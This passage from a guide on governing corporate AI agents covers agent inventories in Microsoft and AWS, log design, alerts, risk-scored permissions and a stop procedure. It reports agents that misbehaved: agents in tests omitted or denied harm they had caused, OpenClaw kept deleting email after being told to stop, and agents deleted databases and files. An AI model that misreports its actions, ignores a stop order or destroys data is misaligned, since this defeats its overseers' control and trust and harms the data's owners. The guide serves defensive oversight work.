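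For agents on employees' computers, Agent 365 relies on Defender, Microsoft's security software. In October 2026, Microsoft raised the number of agent types Defender recognises from 25 to 60, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026). Microsoft says Defender shows who uses each agent, on which device, and whether the agent approves its own actions automatically. In May, Microsoft promised a preview that maps the cloud resources each agent's sign-ins can reach. The map would help security teams decide where to look first, because the same coding assistant is a bigger risk on a cloud engineer's laptop than on an intern's.

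Defender can search only devices that the company has enrolled, and the search also requires a particular licence, according to Microsoft's documentation. It therefore misses an agent on a contractor's own laptop. It probably also misses one that an employee wrote from scratch. The registry also omits agents on cloud platforms that nobody has connected to it, and Microsoft's portals can show different totals.

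AWS keeps a record of agents built on its agent services, but not of agents that run elsewhere with AWS credentials. Those agents still need a role or an access key, and AWS shows when each role or key was last used, so the list of roles and keys works as a second inventory. Outside AWS, companies can often find agents that scans have missed by checking which apps employees have connected to their mailboxes and which AI subscriptions appear in their expense claims.

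*Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) also describes a Microsoft preview feature that acts on the search results. A computer with an unapproved agent fails the company's device check and loses access to company data. Losing access also stops the employee from working, so it makes sense to ask staff to declare their agents first.

### What a useful log entry contains

A log should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct an action. For one deletion by the cost agent, the entry might read as follows.

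| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | The engineer who started the task, and the one who approved the deletion |
| Agent | Cost agent, using the clean-up role |
| Task | Clean-up 14, with the list of 22 disks |
| Tool call | Delete a disk, at 10:17:04, with the exact arguments |
| Target | The disk's identifier, in the production account |
| Result | Deleted, or refused and by which rule |

No single system normally holds all of this. AWS records the role, the call, the target and the result, but not who asked for the clean-up. The agent's runtime holds the person's identity and the task. The program that requests AWS credentials can connect the two by putting the task number in the session name, which AWS then records with every call.

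The log entries have to come from these systems, because an agent's own account is not evidence. Agents in Wang and colleagues' tests often left out or denied the harm they had done. Investigators can still use an agent's explanation to decide where to look, but they should check it against the log.

Surapani and colleagues recommend storing logs so that nobody can alter earlier entries, since an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. In AWS, the simplest way is to send the logs to a separate account that the agent's roles can't reach. The researchers also warn that a complete log may contain personal data and is worth stealing. The log should not contain secrets, and few people should be able to read it.

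AWS records changes to resources by default, but companies have to turn on and pay for logs of which files someone opens in its storage service. Without those logs, a company may learn that an agent had access to customer files but not whether it read them.

### When the log names the wrong person

Suppose a sales manager asks her AI agent to tidy a shared folder, and it deletes 300 contracts. The agent works through delegated access, so the document system lists her as the person who deleted them. The sign-in record labels the session as an agent's, but an investigator who looks only at the folder's history may never see that label. If the agent used her logged-in browser instead, there may be no label at all.

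The agent's own log can show who deleted the file if it records a deletion of that file at the same second. Without such a log, the company can't safely say whether she deleted it.

Stronger cryptography wouldn't fully solve this. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key authorised an agent from proof that the person intended a particular action. A signed record can prove that a manager approved "tidy the folder", but not that they meant to lose the contracts. Employers should therefore be slow to discipline someone just because their name is in a log.

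### Warning signs and late alerts

Some events justify an alert for almost any agent:

- Bulk deletion or overwriting.
- New credentials, such as an access key or another connected app, because they may keep working after someone stops the agent.
- Changed protections, such as a removed lock or an edited "keep" label. These often come before the damage, so they give the earliest useful warning.
- Activity at unusual hours or in unusual volume.
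- Repeated refusals, which suggest that the agent is looking for a way around a rule.

Surapani and colleagues also describe monitoring that learns an agent's normal behaviour and reports departures from it. This is easy for an agent that repeats the same job. A general assistant may search contracts one day and rebuild a spreadsheet the next, so unusual activity is a much weaker sign of a problem.

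An alert often comes too late to prevent the loss. PocketOS's database was gone in nine seconds, while AWS typically takes about five minutes to deliver its activity log. A rough estimate of the damage is

actions before the stop = actions per minute × (minutes until the alert + minutes until someone stops the agent)

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 20 customer records a minute. If the alert takes five minutes to arrive and the person on duty needs another ten to stop the agent, the company loses 20 × 15 = 300 records. A program that cuts off the agent as soon as the alert arrives reduces the loss to 100. A limit of 50 deletions an hour, built into the tool, would keep it to 50 in the first hour, even without an alert. Alerts are more useful for slow harm, such as an agent copying a few files every night.

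### Permissions that tighten as risk rises

Microsoft wants to automate the response to risky agent behaviour. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026) announced controls on 19 October that give each agent a continually updated risk score. The score uses signals from the agent's identity, its device, the data it touches and the network, and it rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. According to Digital Matters, as the score rises, the system can restrict the agent to read-only access, narrow the data it can reach, end temporary access early or require a person's approval. It can also shut the agent down.

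Microsoft also plans Guardian Agents, AI agents that supervise other agents and step in as the risk grows. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents*, reports that they are meant to leave a record that people can review. Guardian Agents will need powerful permissions to supervise and step in, so they belong in the inventory too, and each needs its own way to be stopped.

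By early December 2026, customers could use only part of this.

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Finding known agents on employees' computers | Available on Windows, preview on macOS |
| Blocking sign-ins by agents that Entra rates as high-risk | Available with the right licences |
| One risk score across Microsoft's products | Preview since 17 November |
| Temporary administrator rights for agents | Preview since 17 November |
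| Access that ends with the task | Announced in October without a date |
| Restrictions that tighten as the score rises | Announced in October without a date; GeekWire reported a private preview |
| Guardian Agents | Announced in October without a date |

The new risk controls in the second row predate the October plans. AdminDroid says they require Microsoft 365 E7, at $99 per user per month, or Agent 365 with a Defender licence. Digital Matters notes that Microsoft's cheaper Business plans include the basic registry, which is a good place for a small organisation to start.

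Like an alert, a risk score that rises after the first harmful action can come too late. A single command destroyed DataTalks.Club's platform. Removing write access first also doesn't stop data theft, because the agent can still read the data. A company that tries the preview should check how often legitimate but unusual work, such as closing the books at year-end, raises the score.

### Whether agents are a new kind of insider

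Security teams use the word "insider" for employees and contractors who can do harm with access the company gave them. Microsoft argues that agents are insiders too. Lagonsin reports Microsoft's view that models learn to achieve outcomes rather than to exercise an organisation's judgement, so an agent may behave badly even without an attacker. Microsoft's *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026) adds that agents can be manipulated and that they work at machine speed. Abdo stresses that agents are not inherently malicious.

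Cosgrove (2026) objects in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents only amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Much of this is true. The token at PocketOS was too powerful before any agent found it, and staff could open badly shared SharePoint files before anyone installed Copilot. Microsoft (2026) partly agrees, warning in its November announcements for Entra that agents inherit unnecessary privileges and that "today's identity backlog becomes tomorrow's agent security problem."

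The objection is useful for setting spending priorities, since a company with old keys and open sites should fix those before it buys a risk score, which Microsoft has a commercial reason to recommend. But inherited access doesn't explain all of the risk. An agent can delete 48,000 files in under two minutes, which an employee with the same rights would rarely do, and copies of an agent can keep running on a server after its account is disabled. Agents therefore need their own log entries and their own stop procedure, whether or not anyone calls them insiders.

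### Stopping an agent

Closing the chat window may not stop the agent, because the window only displays the conversation and the runtime often keeps working on a server. A timer can also start the agent again later, and a cloud provider will finish a deletion it has already accepted. Typing "stop" isn't reliable either. OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's email after she told it to stop.

A full stop takes five steps:

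1. **End the session.** Stop the program that runs the agent, but don't delete the machine it runs on, because its memory and temporary files may be the best record of what happened.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** Disabling an account in Entra prevents new tokens, but an existing access token may work for up to 90 minutes. In AWS, a policy that denies the role everything also applies to credentials it has already issued. Look for any keys the agent created or found.
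3. **Check scheduled jobs and sub-agents.** Turn off timers, queued actions and any agents that the first one started. Surapani and colleagues count the automatic withdrawal of access from sub-agents and pending calls among the unsolved problems, so someone has to work through a list.
4. **Preserve the logs.** Copy them before a retention limit or a restart removes them, along with the agent's instructions and the conversation.
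5. **Restore the data.** Wait until the agent has lost its access, or it may delete the restored copy as well.

Shared credentials make it harder to stop an agent. Compass Security (2026) warns that a stolen blueprint credential in Entra may affect every agent created from that blueprint, so disabling one agent isn't enough. A company using these agents also has to replace the credential, which may interrupt every agent that uses it.

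### The cost agent's stop procedure

The cost agent's inventory entry names its three sponsors, its roles in AWS, its SharePoint folder and its Teams channel. An alert goes to the cloud engineer on duty if the agent attempts a deletion outside a clean-up task, if anyone changes a "keep" label during one, or if a new key appears for the agent. That engineer can stop the agent without asking anyone:

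1. Stop the agent's program, and the separate program that carries out approved deletions. Leave both machines in place.
2. Run a prepared script that denies everything to the agent's own AWS role, its reading roles and its clean-up role.
3. Disable the agent's identity in Entra and its Teams account, if it has one. If its certificate may have leaked, remove that from the blueprint. No other agent uses this blueprint, so nothing else breaks.
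4. Turn off the Monday timer and cancel any open clean-up task. The agent has no sub-agents.
5. Save the runtime's log, the engineer's list, the approvals and the Teams thread. The AWS logs are already in an account that the agent can't reach.
6. Compare the deleted disks with the list, restore any that have copies, and tell the owners of the rest.

The finance manager is a sponsor, so she can disable the agent in Entra herself. This stops its reports but not its work in AWS, so she also has to call the engineer on duty. The team practises the procedure twice a year in the test account and times it. During a clean-up, the second engineer can prevent further deletions more quickly by withholding approval, which is required for each disk.
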